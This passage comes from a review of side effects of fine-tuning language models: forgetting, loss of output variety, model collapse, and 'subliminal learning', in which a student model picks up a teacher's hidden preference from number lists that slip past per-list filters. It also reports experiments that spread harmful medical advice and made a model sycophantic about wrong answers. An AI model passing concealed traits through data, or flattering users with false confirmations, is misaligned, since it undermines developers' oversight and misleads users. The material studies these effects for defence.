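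Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the loss of other skills in larger models. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one task at a time, using answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama for SFT, and averaged the change in performance on other tasks, including safety tests. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
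|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic game | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

These losses are severe. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less, between 5.6 and 29.2 points. The learning rate contributed to the forgetting. At a tenth of the usual rate, SFT caused less forgetting but never reached the same score on the new task, even with more epochs. KL is a useful guide, but Chen and colleagues also found that it did not always predict forgetting in their runs.

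Both studies started from trained assistants, which could lose conversational and safety skills. A base model has fewer of these skills, but SFT can still harm its knowledge, as it did with PaLM 2-S.

### Remedies for forgetting

If distance is the problem, the student could write its own training responses. Chen and colleagues found that generating these once, before training, was not enough to prevent forgetting, even when they kept only correct responses. When they regenerated the responses at the start of every epoch, the student forgot little or nothing and scored as well on the new task as it did when trained on the larger teacher's answers. This method requires a way to check answers and a starting model that gets some right. An untuned base model may need worked examples in its prompt to produce correct answers.

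A KL penalty adds the model's divergence from the original model to the loss, which discourages changes on inputs where its behaviour should stay the same. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this penalty with mixing extra examples into the training data in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good conduct to try to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects.

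Mixing in the examples slightly worsened behaviour outside medicine. Giving them more weight improved behaviour outside medicine but weakened the behaviour the training was meant to teach. A KL penalty on the same examples, or DPO on pairs of good and bad answers, gave a better trade-off, though neither method removed it.

They saw a similar trade-off when teaching a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, and the tuned model became more likely to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities. A KL penalty again looked promising, but results varied a lot between runs.

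The penalty may work better because it keeps the model close to its own earlier probabilities, while mixing pulls it towards the wording of the extra examples. The extra examples also need to be varied enough, as a more varied set worked better in the medical experiment. Both sets were small and about conduct, so mixing in a large amount of general instruction data might still protect other skills.

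LoRA reduces forgetting less reliably than its reputation suggests. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that it learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found the same on GPT-2 at the learning rate that produced the best learning, but at lower rates full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning each taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 168 new answers on a general knowledge test. The model lost 176 old answers with LoRA and 188 with full fine-tuning. On medical questions, it lost slightly more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

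LoRA compares well with its variants. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tested six such methods, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. But Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA did little better than ordinary SFT at preventing the loss of facts, at any rank they tried.

### Uniform output

When prompted for a story a hundred times, a base model will write many different stories, but a tuned model is more likely to write versions of the same one, even if no single story repeats text within itself.

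SFT encourages uniform output because a dataset usually has one response per request. The loss for that example is lowest when the model gives the response a probability of 1, even if many other responses would be just as good. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) confirms across several models that output narrows after SFT. It attributes this to training that neglects patterns that are rare in the data and to the model forgetting alternatives it knew before.

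The Vendi score measures variety by estimating how many substantially different texts a set contains. Ten equally common and completely different answers score 10. If one answer makes up 91% of the set and the other nine make up 1% each, the score falls to 1.65. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found significantly lower scores for instruction-tuned models than for their base versions, both in wording and in meaning.

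These comparisons cover all of post-training, so SFT may not be the main cause of the lost variety. In the two OLMo models that *Mind the Gap* followed through each stage, DPO reduced variety much more than SFT did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and found that the stage where most variety is lost depends on the training data. The reasoning models, tuned on a narrow set of worked solutions from a teacher, lost more at SFT, while the chat models lost more at DPO. Stopping the reasoning models from writing out their reasoning didn't restore the variety and made their answers worse.

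Klypa and Cherednichenko propose a new loss called TOFU as a remedy. It builds on focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well and so relatively more to rare patterns. They report more varied output of similar quality. A developer can also collect several different responses to each open-ended request, so that the training data doesn't imply that only one is right.

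### Model collapse over repeated generations

A single round of SFT on synthetic data can narrow a model's output, but "model collapse" usually means damage that builds up when each model trains on the previous model's output. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term. They showed that models degrade if every generation trains only on synthetic data, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) recounts.

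A simple case shows why, and why keeping the original data helps. Suppose the first model estimates an average from n real measurements, and each later model estimates it from n numbers that its predecessor generated. Each round adds a fresh random error of the same size, so after G rounds the expected squared error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = G\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ² is the variance of the measurements. It grows without limit. If each model instead trains on the real data together with everything generated so far, round k makes up only 1/k of the data, and the error is

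$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\frac{1}{k^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After ten rounds, replacing the data multiplies the original error by 10, while accumulating it multiplies the error by 1.55, a factor that stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) extends earlier work on such cases and concludes that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and models collapse rapidly even when data accumulates.

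*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that harm persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. But it uses a stricter test, comparing a mixture with an equal amount of real data. In the example above, the error after ten rounds of accumulated data is 1.55 times the original, while the same quantity of real data would have cut it to 0.1 times. Keeping the original data stops the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data.

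This risk arises when successive students train on one another's answers, not when a developer tunes one base model on one teacher's output. The easiest precaution is to keep the first dataset in every later mixture.

### Inherited traits

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Software discarded any reply that contained anything else, which removed 23 to 38% of the data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then trained a copy of the same model, which had never seen the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named owls more often than it had before training.

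The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open models. It occurred mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from numbers the teacher generated, but only if both have the same network. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal state in roughly the same direction whatever the user asks, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same network can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour cats. In a different network, the direction that means "cats" has other effects on numbers, so the student can't learn the preference from the data.

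To test this, they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the matching shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The explanation also predicts when transfer will fail. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never produced the preference, and students didn't learn it from the numbers either.

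The trace that carries a trait can be very simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequencies of its first numbers. Small Pythia models still picked up 40 to 92% as much of the trait as they did from the original numbers. A filter that checks one list at a time cannot detect this pattern.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. The untuned model said "wolf" in 8.9% of answers about its favourite animal. These are the rates after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, at rank 32:

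| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student's preference was strong only when training and testing used the same assistant name. Nief and colleagues removed most of it by disabling the LoRA adapters at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. They could not check whether LoRA also explains the stronger results in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

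Most of this evidence comes from experiments on favourite animals, using teacher models given a system prompt. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that once a trait has reached the first student, it can persist through a chain of models, fading slowly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait may miss the related one.

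Choosing a teacher from another model family is the simplest protection against inherited traits, but it conflicts with the best remedy for forgetting, which is to train a model on its own responses. A developer who uses that remedy should generate the responses without any system prompt that gives the model traits the student isn't supposed to have.
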